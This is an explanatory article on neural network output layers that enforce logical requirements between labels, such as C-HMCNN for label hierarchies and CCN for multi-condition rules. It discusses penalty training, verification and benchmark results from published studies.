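# Neural network output layers that guarantee logical requirements

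## What is a constraint layer, and what does it promise?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers. Training uses examples to set the network's many adjustable values, called weights. A constraint layer is a fixed computation at the end of the network that converts whatever numbers the network produces into an output that satisfies conditions specified in advance. People who build classifiers and controllers often know such conditions. For example, a picture of a stomach is also a picture of the gastrointestinal system, and a traffic light is not red and green at the same time. Trained networks can still break rules this simple, as Giunchiglia noted in *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?* (2026). She proposes compiling the rules into the network so that its outputs comply by design.

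### Scores, thresholds and training

Suppose a classifier for medical images has two labels, "stomach" and "gastrointestinal system". For each image, the network gives each label a score between 0 and 1. These scores are the network's raw output, before any rule is enforced. The user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the prediction consists of every label whose score exceeds it, so an image can receive both labels, one or neither. If "stomach" scores 0.8 and "gastrointestinal system" scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 predicts "stomach" without "gastrointestinal system", which can't be correct because the stomach is part of that system.

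Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels in the examples. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. The relation between the two labels is not part of this procedure. If every stomach image in the training data has both labels, the network will probably learn the pattern, but it could still break it on a new image.

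### The allowed set and the one-line guarantee

A requirement is a formal condition that every prediction must satisfy. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes a set of requirements as delimiting the outputs that can meaningfully go with each input. *S*(*x*) denotes the set of outputs allowed for input *x*. The stomach rule permits three of the four label combinations (both labels, "gastrointestinal system" alone, neither). Keeping the stomach score no higher than the gastrointestinal score is enough to satisfy this rule, because the gastrointestinal score then passes any threshold that the stomach score passes. The rule is the same for all images, but *S* depends on *x* because other requirements vary with the input. For example, a drone's controller might have to pitch the craft up in a fast dive but be free to choose at other times.

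A constraint layer is a function *P* that takes a raw output *z* and the input *x* and satisfies

*P*(*z*, *x*) ∈ *S*(*x*) for every *z* and every *x*.

For the stomach rule, one such function raises the gastrointestinal score to match the stomach score whenever the gastrointestinal score is lower, so (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0.8). Another lowers the stomach score instead and returns (0.3, 0.3). Layers for whole hierarchies of labels extend the same idea.

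If *f*(*x*; *w*) is the raw output of a network with weights *w*, the final output is *P*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *x*). This output must lie in *S*(*x*), because *P*(*z*, *x*) lies in *S*(*x*) for every *z*. The guarantee therefore holds for any *f*, including a network with random weights or one that has been retrained, and for inputs unlike anything in the training data. It also holds whether the layer is present during training, so that the network adapts to it, or is added afterwards as post-processing.

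The guarantee covers only the relation between the labels, not whether they are correct. A layer that ignores *z* and always returns "neither label" meets the definition but is useless. Suppose the image shows a knee and the raw scores are again 0.8 and 0.3. The layer that raises scores now returns two wrong labels where the raw output had one, yet the result is compliant. Most of the work in designing a layer is therefore choosing well among the compliant outputs.

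The definition requires *S*(*x*) to contain at least one output for every input. If the stomach rule is combined with the requirements that every image shows a stomach and that none shows the gastrointestinal system, the allowed set is empty, so no function can return a member of it. Contradictions between two labels are easy to spot. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not" over many labels, deciding whether any compliant prediction exists is the satisfiability problem of propositional logic, which is NP-complete and has no known method that is fast in all cases. When the rules do not depend on the input, one check before use is enough.

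### How often trained networks break simple rules

Evidence from driving video suggests that violations like the one in the stomach example are not rare. For *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) started from an existing dataset of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long. Its annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box labels from a set of 41, covering ten kinds of agent, nineteen actions and twelve locations. The team wrote rules about these labels by hand, dropped those that followed from others, and kept only the 243 that the annotations satisfied in every box.

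Each rule is a clause, an "or" of labels and negated labels. The stomach rule, for example, becomes "not stomach, or gastrointestinal system". Of the 243 clauses, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on one traffic light. Two require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The remaining 27 have the form "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Together, the 243 clauses cut the roughly 2.2 trillion possible label combinations down to 4,985,868, or about two in every million. The team left out rules that real traffic breaks, such as one requiring pedestrians to use crossings. A clause can still fit the annotations and be false of real roads, as with one that rules out a braking cyclist.

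Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained six detectors that were state of the art at the time, without using the rules in training, and counted violations at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. In the best case, at threshold 0.1, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one requirement, and at 0.9, 99% did. All six detectors sometimes predicted that a light was both red and green. Higher accuracy did not always mean fewer violations, since one of the more accurate detectors broke more rules than a less accurate one.

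These figures describe detectors from 2022, and later ones may do better. At a threshold of 1, every label is off, and this empty prediction breaks exactly two requirements, the ones for an agent and a location. The detectors' predictions also broke about two requirements each, so a good part of the violation rate, especially at high thresholds, probably comes from missing labels rather than contradictory ones, though a car's planning software can do little with either.

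### Penalising violations during training

The obvious remedy is to put the rules into the loss. Penalty training minimises

prediction loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty grows with the size of the violation and λ sets its weight. This needs a differentiable logic, meaning a translation of logical formulas into numbers whose gradient training can follow. In one such system, DL2, the condition *a* ≤ *b* becomes max(0, *a* − *b*), "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. The raw scores 0.8 and 0.3 then incur a penalty of 0.5. Fuzzy logics use degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead. In the Gödel version "or" is a maximum and "not" subtracts from 1, so the stomach clause has truth max(1 − 0.8, 0.3) = 0.3 and the penalty is the missing 0.7.

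Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan point out in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models* that adding a penalty to the loss does not guarantee that the constraint holds. Training minimises the sum of the prediction loss and the penalty, so it can leave the constraint partly violated if that lowers the prediction loss enough. It also computes the penalty on only a finite number of inputs.

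In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) measured how much the penalty helps in practice. During training, they searched near each training image for an altered version that broke the rule, and penalised the network on that version. They then ran a stronger search of the same kind on the trained networks and recorded how often the rule still held. The table gives three of their tasks. For handwritten digits, no class probability may move by more than 0.1 when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. For traffic signs, the combined probability of each group of related signs must be very high or very low. For everyday objects, the rules have the form "if the image may be a cat, dog must score at least as high as frog".

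| Task | Training | Correct predictions | Rule holds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No penalty | 99.17% | 0.02% |
| | DL2 | 92.97% | 80.82% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 91.02% | 93.47% |
| Traffic signs | No penalty | 98.66% | 63.61% |
| | DL2 | 98.27% | 88.61% |
| | Fuzzy logic (Łukasiewicz) | 98.05% | 94.21% |
| Everyday objects | No penalty | 62.83% | 36.96% |
| | DL2 | 65.54% | 61.69% |
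| | Fuzzy logic (Łukasiewicz) | 18.66% | 97.07% |

Penalties raise compliance in every row, with almost no loss of accuracy on traffic signs. But compliance never reaches 100%, and the last row shows how a network can come close for the wrong reason. An "if … then" rule holds automatically when its "if" part is false, and the network satisfied the cat rule by giving "cat" a low score even for cats. A classifier could satisfy the stomach rule in the same way, by never recognising a stomach.

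Results are similar for a drone controller, whose output is a number. *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to steer a simulated glider, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, along a straight descending line. The network's single output shifts the glider's centre of mass. One requirement was that the glider pitch up whenever it is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly. Without a penalty, the network met this requirement in 0% of random situations. With DL2, it met it in 100% of random situations and 95.31% of those chosen by an attack. With fuzzy logic, the figures were 100% and 92.19%. The typical steering error more than tripled with the penalties, from 0.00036 to about 0.0012, which is a tenth of the output's range.

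The penalty did even less for compliance on ROAD-R, where Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three fuzzy logics at three penalty weights and never saw a significant drop in the number of non-compliant predictions, although detection often improved. Better learning may be the stronger reason to use penalties. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023) used a Gödel penalty to raise a detector's average precision from 26.81 to 30.76 with only a fifth of the ROAD-R labels available. A network trained with a penalty in its loss can also end in a constraint layer.

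### Testing and verifying the finished network

Testing runs the trained network on chosen inputs and counts violations. *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) states the limitation: "Not finding a counterexample does not mean there is none!" In the glider example, the penalised controller looked perfect on random situations, but a deliberate search then found failures. A deliberate search can miss failures too, because it is a better-targeted test that still checks only some inputs.

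A verifier treats the finished network as a mathematical formula and either proves that no input in a stated region breaks the rule or finds one that does. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained very small digit classifiers to keep the correct digit's score above a fixed value under pixel changes of up to 0.4. Attacks found no violations in the networks trained with a penalty for breaking the rule. The researchers then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 test images, with a limit of 30 seconds each. For the DL2 network, it finished on 356 images and proved the rule for 73 of them (20.5%). For the fuzzy-logic network, it finished on 293 and proved the rule for 27 (9.2%). Marabou is a complete method, so for each of the other images it finished, a violation exists that the attacks missed.

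Newer penalties narrow the difference. DL2's penalty is exactly zero once a rule holds, so the search for counterexamples has no gradient to follow. Flinkow and Monahan replaced it with a smooth version that never reaches zero. They tested the rule that a network classifying images of a die must not predict two opposite faces at once. At the largest of three ranges of pixel change, the share of images verified to satisfy the rule rose from 1.5% with DL2 to 91.2%, while correct predictions fell from 82.6% to 78.9%. This is work in progress on a single task, but it suggests that the low verified rates of 2024 are not inherent to penalty training. A constraint layer could prevent the network from predicting opposite faces together on any image, without a verifier.

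Verification has its own drawbacks. The general problem is NP-hard, and for images the proofs cover only small regions around particular pictures, because nobody can define the region of all meaningful images. A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so changing the weights requires a new proof. In preliminary experiments, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* found that rounding errors can make the results of several leading verifiers unsound.

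Even a sound proof may establish little. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to find how far above the target line the glider must be before its controller always pitches down. The distance was 46 metres for an ordinary controller and 27 to 30 metres for controllers trained for robustness or with penalties. For the matching rule below the line, it was 42 metres for every controller. The glider's positions in the data span only about 46 metres in height, so some of these proofs cover almost no situations, and the team judged the margins useless in practice. Marabou did prove the pitch-up rule for every controller they tried, including the ordinary one, although the ordinary controller of Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, a larger network, had failed it every time.

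Verification can establish some properties that a constraint on a single output cannot. Kessler and colleagues used a second tool, which models the flight as well as the controller, to show that from a narrow range of starting heights, a robustly trained controller brings the glider within two metres of the line after 20 seconds. This result concerns a trajectory, which depends on aerodynamics as much as on the network.

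### Rejecting non-compliant outputs

The last alternative is to check every prediction and withhold those that fail. Every prediction that passes is compliant, whatever the input and weights, and the proof is as short as the one for a constraint layer. Checking is also easier than repairing. A program can check 41 labels against 243 clauses in a single pass, whereas finding the compliant prediction that changes the fewest labels is, in general, another NP-complete problem.

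A filter of this kind leaves some inputs without an answer. Applied to the 2022 ROAD-R detectors, it would have discarded more than nine in ten predictions, and a car cannot wait for a better one. The system therefore needs a fallback output for when the check fails. If the fallback always lies in *S*(*x*), the filter and fallback together map every raw output to an allowed one, which makes them a constraint layer. It is a crude one, because when it rejects a prediction, it discards everything the network computed about that input.

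## How can a network be made to predict every parent of a predicted class?

Either raising the gastrointestinal score or lowering the stomach score fixes a violation of the stomach rule, but real label systems chain thousands of such rules together. The Gene Ontology, which catalogues what genes and their products do, supplies more than 4,000 labels in some of the datasets used to compare classifiers, and a label can have several parent labels. Choosing labels from such a system is called hierarchical multi-label classification.

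A class is a child of the broader classes directly above it, which are its parents. Its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, and its descendants are all the classes below it. An input can belong to several branches at once, and its correct classes need not reach the bottom of the hierarchy. A prediction that contains a class must also contain all of that class's ancestors. A child is never more common than its parent, so the deepest classes often have very few training examples.

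In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020), Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz designed a constraint layer for this task and a loss for training a network through it, and called the combination C-HMCNN. Their follow-up, *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), adds a proof about the loss and extends the method to rules with several conditions.

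### The maximum over descendants

Let *h*(*A*) be the raw score of class *A*, and let *D*(*A*) be the set containing *A* and all its descendants. The layer's output for *A* is

*c*(*A*) = max of *h*(*B*) over all *B* in *D*(*A*).

Suppose the hierarchy also has a label for the antrum, which is part of the stomach, and the raw scores are 0.7 for "antrum", 0.4 for "stomach" and 0.5 for "gastrointestinal system". The layer outputs 0.7 for all three. A "colon" label with a raw score of 0.2 and no descendants keeps its 0.2, because the layer passes scores only from a label to its ancestors.

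If *B* is a child of *A*, every member of *D*(*B*) is also in *D*(*A*). Adding members to a set can't lower its maximum, so *c*(*B*) ≤ *c*(*A*). As with the stomach rule, the parent then passes every threshold that the child passes, so the predictions comply.

Requiring a parent to score at least as high as its child is a stronger condition than requiring compliance at one threshold. Scores of 0.9 for a child and 0.8 for its parent comply at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.85 the network would predict the child without the parent. Because the layer orders the scores, the user can change the threshold later without rechecking compliance.

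The computation is easy to run on a graphics processor. A table with one row and one column per class records which classes descend from which. The program multiplies each row by the raw scores, entry by entry, which sets every score to zero except those of the class and its descendants. It then takes the maximum of the row. The table contains no trained weights, and its size depends on the square of the number of classes, not the depth of the hierarchy. For 4,130 classes, it has about 17 million entries.

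### Lowering the child instead

The opposite repair gives each class the minimum of its own raw score and those of all its ancestors. This also guarantees that every parent of a predicted class is predicted, because the child's minimum includes every score in the parent's minimum and so can't exceed it. Several earlier neural classifiers for hierarchies applied this minimum after training.

Both repairs guarantee compliance, but they cause different errors because raising can only add labels and lowering can only remove them. If the narrow label is right, raising adds a broad label that the network missed. If it is wrong, as with the knee image, raising adds a second error, and in a deep hierarchy one false label spreads to every ancestor. The better repair therefore depends on whether the network is more reliable on narrow or broad classes, which can vary from class to class. C-HMCNN always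 raises, but it trains the network with the layer attached so that the network can adapt to it.

### Why the ordinary loss teaches the wrong lesson

Attaching the layer during training isn't enough. The usual loss for such classifiers, cross-entropy, adds −ln(score) for every true label and −ln(1 − score) for every false one. Without a constraint layer, training on this loss raises the scores of true labels and lowers those of false ones.

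Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz give a small example in which this goes wrong. The child is false with a raw score of 0.3, and the parent is true with a raw score of 0.1. An image of a colon would fit, with "stomach" as the child and "gastrointestinal system" as the parent. The layer outputs 0.3 for both, so the loss is

−ln(1 − *h*(child)) − ln(*h*(child)).

The second term is meant to train the parent, but the layer has replaced the parent's score with the child's, so the derivative for the parent's raw score is 0. The derivative for the child's score is 1/(1 − 0.3) − 1/0.3, or about −1.9. Training moves a score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so it raises the stomach score on an image without a stomach and leaves the gastrointestinal score at 0.1.

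The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a false class has *n* true ancestors and its score, *h*, is higher than all of theirs. All *n* ancestors are then assigned its score, and the loss becomes −ln(1 − *h*) − *n* ln(*h*), which is lowest at *h* = *n*/(*n* + 1). Training therefore pushes the false class's score towards 0.5 if it has one true ancestor, and towards 0.91, well above most thresholds, if it has ten. This happens only on examples where a false class outscores a true ancestor, but these are probably common early in training, when the scores are close to arbitrary.

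### A loss that leaves out false descendants

The remedy is to let a true class borrow only from descendants that are also true. The modified loss for a class *A* is

- −ln(max of *h*(*B*) over the true classes *B* in *D*(*A*)), if *A* is true;
- −ln(1 − *c*(*A*)), if *A* is false.

The total loss is the sum over all classes. In the example, the false child drops out of the parent's maximum and the loss becomes −ln(1 − *h*(child)) − ln(*h*(parent)). The derivatives are now about 1.4 for the child and −10 for the parent, so training lowers the child's output and raises the parent's. The modified loss needs the correct labels, which are available only in training, so when the network is in use, the layer takes the maximum over all descendants as before.

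Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove in general that, on every training example, the derivative of the modified loss with respect to *h*(*A*) is at most 0 if *A* is true and at least 0 if *A* is false. They do this by checking the only terms in which *h*(*A*) can appear, which are those for *A* and its ancestors.

If *A* is true, all its ancestors are also true, because the training labels obey the hierarchy. The loss term for each of these classes is minus the logarithm of a maximum. If *h*(*A*) is that maximum, the term contributes −1/*h*(*A*), which is negative, to the derivative of the loss with respect to *h*(*A*). Otherwise it contributes 0.

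If *A* is false, the terms for its true ancestors leave out *A* and contribute 0. The terms for *A* and its false ancestors have the form −ln(1 − *c*). Each contributes the positive amount 1/(1 − *h*(*A*)) if *h*(*A*) is the maximum, and 0 otherwise. In both cases, no contribution has the wrong sign, so their sum doesn't either.

The theorem is about raw scores, but a training step changes weights that many classes share, so a step that helps one class can still hurt another, as in any network. The theorem rules out only the error that the layer itself introduced.

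A toy problem shows how much this error can matter. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz placed nine rectangles in a square and made each one a class, with one class an ancestor of all the others and another a descendant of all the others. They trained a network with seven hidden neurons ten times with each loss, keeping the layer in both cases. On a score where 1 is perfect, the ordinary loss averaged 0.938 and the modified loss 0.974. The best run with each loss scored 0.990, but results varied much more between runs with the ordinary loss, whose worst run scored 0.871, compared with 0.964 for the modified loss.

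### Delegation

The theorem allows the derivative for a true class to be 0, which is useful. For example, if a stomach image has raw scores of 0.8 for "stomach" and 0.3 for "gastrointestinal system", both of them true, the layer outputs 0.8 for both classes and the modified loss is −2 ln(0.8). Training pushes the stomach score up twice as strongly and leaves the gastrointestinal score unchanged. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz say that a class delegates to a descendant when the descendant has the higher raw score and supplies the class's output.

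Delegation means the network doesn't have to learn what the layer will add anyway. The two researchers demonstrated this using networks with only four hidden neurons. The narrow class was a small rectangle, and the broad class was that rectangle together with a larger one. When the small rectangle lies inside the large one, the broad class is a single rectangle and is easy to learn directly. When the two lie apart, the broad class consists of two separate regions, which are hard to outline with four neurons. It is then easier to learn only the large rectangle and let the layer add the small one.

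C-HMCNN learned the convenient solution in each case. For points in the small rectangle, the broad class took its score from the narrow class 0% of the time when the small rectangle was inside the large one, 100% when the two were apart and 85% when they partly overlapped. C-HMCNN did well in all nine positions tested, while two simpler designs each did well in only some. A network that learned both classes separately and then lowered the narrow class's score did poorly when the rectangles were apart. One that learned "narrow" and "broad but not narrow", then took the maximum of the two, got worse when the rectangles overlapped heavily.

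The raw scores of a network trained this way are therefore not meaningful on their own. The gastrointestinal score of 0.3 does not estimate anything, because nothing in training pushed it toward the correct value. Replacing the maximum with the minimum after training would lower the correct stomach score to 0.3 and lose both labels, so the network has to be trained with the same layer it uses for prediction.

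Delegation also changes how much each error counts in the loss. As Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz point out in the journal version of their 2021 paper, if a class at level 1 of the hierarchy delegates to one at level 6, the loss counts an error in the level 6 class's score six times and doesn't count an error in the level 1 class's own score.

### Results on twenty datasets

The main test used 20 standard datasets. Sixteen are for predicting the functions of yeast genes from laboratory measurements, two contain medical images, one covers microalgae and one contains emails from the company Enron. The datasets have between 46 and 4,166 classes, and most have one or two thousand training examples, which is few for so many classes. The network under the layer was small, with two hidden layers.

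The score is the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the classifier predicts, with counts pooled across all classes. Varying the threshold produces the curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier. Random guessing scores roughly the share of labels that are true, which is very small when each gene has only a few of 500 possible functions. On the yeast dataset Gasch1, which has about 500 classes, random guessing scores 0.018 and C-HMCNN scores 0.286. The score measures only accuracy, and every method in the comparison can be made compliant by post-processing.

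C-HMCNN was best on 17 of the 20 datasets, with an average rank of 1.25 among five methods. HMCN-F, a network that combines a loss for each level of the hierarchy with one for the whole hierarchy, came second at 1.90. Clus-Ens, an ensemble of decision trees, came fourth at 3.93. A statistical test comparing C-HMCNN with HMCN-F gave a *p*-value of 0.006, so the lead is unlikely to be chance.

C-HMCNN's lead over HMCN-F is narrow, with a median difference of 0.004 across the datasets. The difference is 0.032 on the emails, and C-HMCNN is far ahead on the microalgae, at 0.758 against 0.530. Its worst loss is on one of the Gene Ontology datasets, at 0.414 against 0.465. The HMCN-F scores come from that method's own paper, because its code wasn't public. Overall, C-HMCNN seems to have matched or slightly beaten the best method of its time while being simpler, since HMCN-F needs more weights for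 every extra level.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also compared C-HMCNN level by level with the two methods they could run themselves, on eight of the datasets. C-HMCNN scored higher at nearly every level, most clearly near the top. They attribute this to the loss, which penalises errors in the upper levels more heavily.

### Is it the layer or the loss?

To separate the two ingredients, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz trained three versions of the network on the eight yeast datasets that use FunCat, a tree of about 500 gene functions. One version trained with ordinary cross-entropy and had the maximum applied only as post-processing. Another trained through the layer with ordinary cross-entropy. The last was C-HMCNN, with the layer and the modified loss. These are the scores from 2021:

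| Dataset | Post-processing | Layer, ordinary loss | Layer, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellcycle | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.255 |
| Derisi | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| Eisen | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.306 |
| Expr | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.302 |
| Gasch1 | 0.265 | 0.262 | 0.286 |
| Gasch2 | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
| Seq | 0.249 | 0.252 | 0.292 |
| Spo | 0.201 | 0.202 | 0.215 |

Training through the layer with the ordinary loss did slightly worse than post-processing on six of the eight datasets, as the gradient analysis suggests. Training with the modified loss did best on all eight, by between 0.005 and 0.040.

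The size of this gain is less certain than it looks in the table. According to the caption, the results come from validation data, which researchers hold back for choosing settings, but the last column is identical to the test scores in the main comparison. Those scores come from a network retrained on the training and validation data together. If the other two versions were not retrained too, some of the gain comes from the extra data.

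The 2020 paper has an earlier version of the experiment, in which post-processing lowered the child instead of raising the parent. In that version, Cellcycle scored 0.220 with post-processing, 0.229 with the layer and ordinary loss, and 0.232 with the layer and modified loss. The layer alone gave most of the improvement, and the modified loss added between 0.001 and 0.014 across the eight datasets. In both experiments, the layer with the modified loss scored best on every dataset, but the results differ on whether the layer helps without the modified loss.

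### Comparisons from 2026

*GHiML* (2026), a system for labelling seafloor images, uses C-HMCNN to enforce the hierarchy during training and calls it the predominant framework for hierarchical classification with constraints. *Hierarchy-Consistent Learning and Adaptive Loss Balancing for Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification* (2025) misleadingly presents C-HMCNN's modified loss as a way of post-processing the results. The loss is used only during training, and the guarantee comes entirely from the layer.

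A more serious concern is that the pooled score can hide poor recall on rare classes. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Detection of Rare Nodes in Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning*, reran C-HMCNN on Cellcycle and got a pooled score of 25.7%, in line with the original. But at a threshold of 0.5, the recall averaged over classes was only 1.74%. Common classes dominate the pooled counts, so a classifier can score respectably while almost never predicting most classes in the hierarchy. Predicting no classes always satisfies the hierarchy's requirements, and the layer can't help with a rare class whose raw score stays low.

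Xu and colleagues changed the loss so that true examples of rare classes count for more and those of common classes for less. This raised the average recall on Cellcycle to 4.59%, while the pooled score barely moved, to 25.5%. It also made the network predict the common classes more often, with higher recall and lower precision, even though they had less weight. The researchers suspect the network had begun to learn broad classes through their descendants, which is another case of delegation. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the way the layer works, since any one of a broad class's many descendants can make the layer predict it.

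The least favourable comparison comes from Stoimchev, Koloski and colleagues (2026), in *HELM*, who label aerial and satellite images. HELM represents each label separately inside an image model and passes information between parents and children through a graph network. To compare the methods, the team put C-HMCNN on top of the same kind of image model. Their "flat" baseline trains on all the labels in the hierarchy but treats them as unrelated. The scores are again areas under the pooled curve:

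| Dataset | C-HMCNN | Flat baseline | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | 0.834 | 0.890 | 0.904 |
| AID | 0.764 | 0.827 | 0.849 |
| DFC-15 | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| MLRSNet | 0.792 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

C-HMCNN performs worse than the flat baseline on all four datasets, so training through the layer seems to have hurt performance here. One possible reason is that Stoimchev and colleagues kept the settings originally recommended for each method, and those for C-HMCNN were chosen for small networks on tables of measurements.

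The comparison also counts only the labels at the bottom of the hierarchy. These have no descendants, so the maximum never changes their scores, and the comparison doesn't measure any benefit to the broader labels. For the same reason, adding the maximum to HELM as post-processing would leave its results in the table unchanged, while guaranteeing that every prediction includes all the parents of each predicted class.

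## Which logical rules between labels can a layer repair?

A hierarchy rule has one label on each side, as in "stomach implies gastrointestinal system". Many facts about labels need more conditions. For example, if an X-ray shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it must show the lower part. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz use this example to introduce CCN (short for "coherent-by-construction network"), their 2021 extension of C-HMCNN to rules of the form

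*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ, not *A*ₖ₊₁, …, not *A*ₙ → *A*.

The commas mean "and". The conditions before the arrow are the rule's body, and the label after it is the head. Only the body can contain negated labels.

### Scoring a rule

CCN scores the body of a rule as the minimum of its label scores, using 1 − score for a negated label. The output for a label is the maximum of its own raw score and the scores of all the bodies that imply it. In a hierarchy, every body is a single label, so the output is the maximum score among the label and its descendants.

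The formula 1 − score works for a threshold of 0.5, where a label fails exactly when its negation passes (ignoring ties). At a threshold of 0.7, a label that scores 0.5 fails, but so does its negation, so a rule that relies on the negation wouldn't act when it should. CCN can use other thresholds if it replaces 1 − score with a decreasing function that maps the threshold to itself. Unlike the hierarchy layer, CCN's layer therefore has to change whenever the user changes the threshold.

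### Computing the labels in the right order

Suppose the layer adds a label because "upper abdomen" is off, and another rule then switches "upper abdomen" on. The added label remains even though the reason for adding it is gone. To avoid this, CCN finalizes a label's value before applying any rule that uses the label's negation. A set of rules is stratified if its labels can be computed in an order that allows this.

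The rules form a graph with an arrow from every label in a rule's body to the rule's head. An arrow is negative if the body negates the label. The rules are stratified exactly when no loop of arrows contains a negative one. CCN then sorts the labels into groups called strata. A label's stratum is 1 plus the largest number of negative arrows on any path leading to it. This gives the fewest strata possible, which speeds up computation because a graphics processor can compute all the labels in a stratum in parallel.

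Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz work through an example with three rules:

- *A*₁ → *A*
- *A*₂ → *A*
- *A*, not *A*₁ → *A*₂

If the abdomen had only two parts, *A* could be "abdomen", *A*₁ "upper abdomen" and *A*₂ "lower abdomen". The only negative arrow runs from *A*₁ to *A*₂. *A* and *A*₂ form a loop, but both of its arrows are positive, so the rules are stratified. Stratum 1 contains *A*₁, and stratum 2 contains *A* and *A*₂.

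Let the raw scores be 0.2 for *A*₁, 0.3 for *A*₂ and 0.6 for *A*. No rule has *A*₁ as its head, so it keeps its 0.2. The layer then computes

*A* = max(0.6, 0.2, 0.3) = 0.6

*A*₂ = max(0.3, min(0.6, 1 − 0.2), min(0.2, 1 − 0.2)) = 0.6.

The outputs for *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A* are therefore 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the network alone would predict an abdomen with no parts, and the layer adds the lower part.

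The last minimum in the formula for *A*₂ comes from the way CCN handles the loop. Before applying the rules of a stratum, CCN substitutes them into one another, so that each output depends only on raw scores and on finished values from earlier strata. Substituting *A*₁ → *A* into the third rule gives "*A*₁, not *A*₁ → *A*₂", whose body can never be true but which still affects the scores. If the raw scores are 0.6 for *A*₁ and 0.3 for the other two, *A* rises to 0.6 and the body of the third rule scores 0.4. The substituted rule raises *A*₂ to 0.4 as well; without it, *A*₂ would stay at 0.3, below the score of a body that implies it. The labels predicted at a threshold of 0.5 are the same in both cases.

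### Minimal, supported and unique

For stratified rules, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that CCN's prediction keeps every label the network predicted and satisfies every rule. They also prove that it is

- minimal, meaning that no smaller set of labels contains the network's labels and satisfies the rules;
- supported, meaning that every added label is the head of a rule whose body holds in the final prediction;
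- unique, meaning that no other set of labels has all these properties.

Minimality alone would not settle the answer in this example. The network predicted only "abdomen", and adding either "lower abdomen" or "upper abdomen" would satisfy all three rules with a single extra label. But "upper abdomen" is not the head of any rule, so the prediction that adds it is not supported.

The choice between the two parts therefore depends on how someone wrote the rule. "Abdomen and not upper implies lower" and "abdomen and not lower implies upper" are logically equivalent, since both require an abdomen to have at least one of its parts, but as CCN rules they lead to different repairs.

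### Training the network to use the rules

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz use the same scores, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, in an example of how training can go wrong. The correct labels are *A* and *A*₁, but the layer has wrongly added *A*₂, whose output comes from *A*. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes that output. The derivative of the loss with respect to *A*'s score is about 0.8, so training lowers the abdomen score on an image that does show the abdomen.

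CCN's modified loss extends the one for hierarchies. If a label is true, it can take its score only from rules whose bodies are true according to the correct labels. If a label is false, the loss uses only the body conditions that are false according to the correct labels. In the example, that condition is "not *A*₁", so the loss pushes the score of *A*₁ up. The derivatives become about −1.7 for *A* and −10 for *A*₁, so training raises both scores. As with hierarchies, the derivative for a label's raw score never has the wrong sign.

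The two researchers repeated their rectangle experiment with these rules. *A*₁ was a rectangle, *A* was the union of that rectangle and another, and *A*₂ was the rest of *A*. Depending on how the rectangles lay, *A* or *A*₂ or both had an awkward shape. A network trained without the layer did poorly on the awkward labels, and applying the rules afterwards could make its predictions worse. CCN learned the easy labels, and its layer inferred the awkward ones. On 16 standard datasets, CCN also outperformed four established multi-label methods that had the rules applied as post-processing.

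### Loops through "not", and rules that forbid

The requirement "*A*₁ or *A*₂" shows what happens without stratification. Someone who doesn't want to favour either label might write it as two rules:

- not *A*₁ → *A*₂
- not *A*₂ → *A*₁

Each label now depends on the negation of the other, so the loop contains negative arrows. If the network predicts neither label, {*A*₁} and {*A*₂} are both minimal and supported, and the rules give no reason to choose one over the other. Applying both rules at once to the raw scores switches on both labels. This satisfies the requirement, but it isn't minimal, and neither label is supported, because each was added on the condition that the other was absent. For rules that are not stratified, there may be several acceptable predictions or none, and finding one can take exponential time. Keeping only one of the two rules solves the problem here, but the layer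 then always adds the same label.

A more serious gap is that CCN cannot express mutual exclusion. The rule "not red, or not green" contains no label that could serve as a head. More generally, a prediction that contains every label satisfies every CCN rule, because every head is on, but it breaks any rule that forbids a combination. No set of CCN rules can therefore express such a rule. CCN also only adds labels, while repairing a light predicted as both red and green requires removing one. Of the 243 requirements in ROAD-R, the driving dataset, 214 forbid a pair of labels, which leaves 29 that CCN could express.

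### How CCN+ handles any clause

Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues removed this restriction in *CCN+* (2024), which accepts any requirement written in propositional logic. The main change is that a rule can end in a negated label, as in "red → not green", so the layer can switch labels off as well as on.

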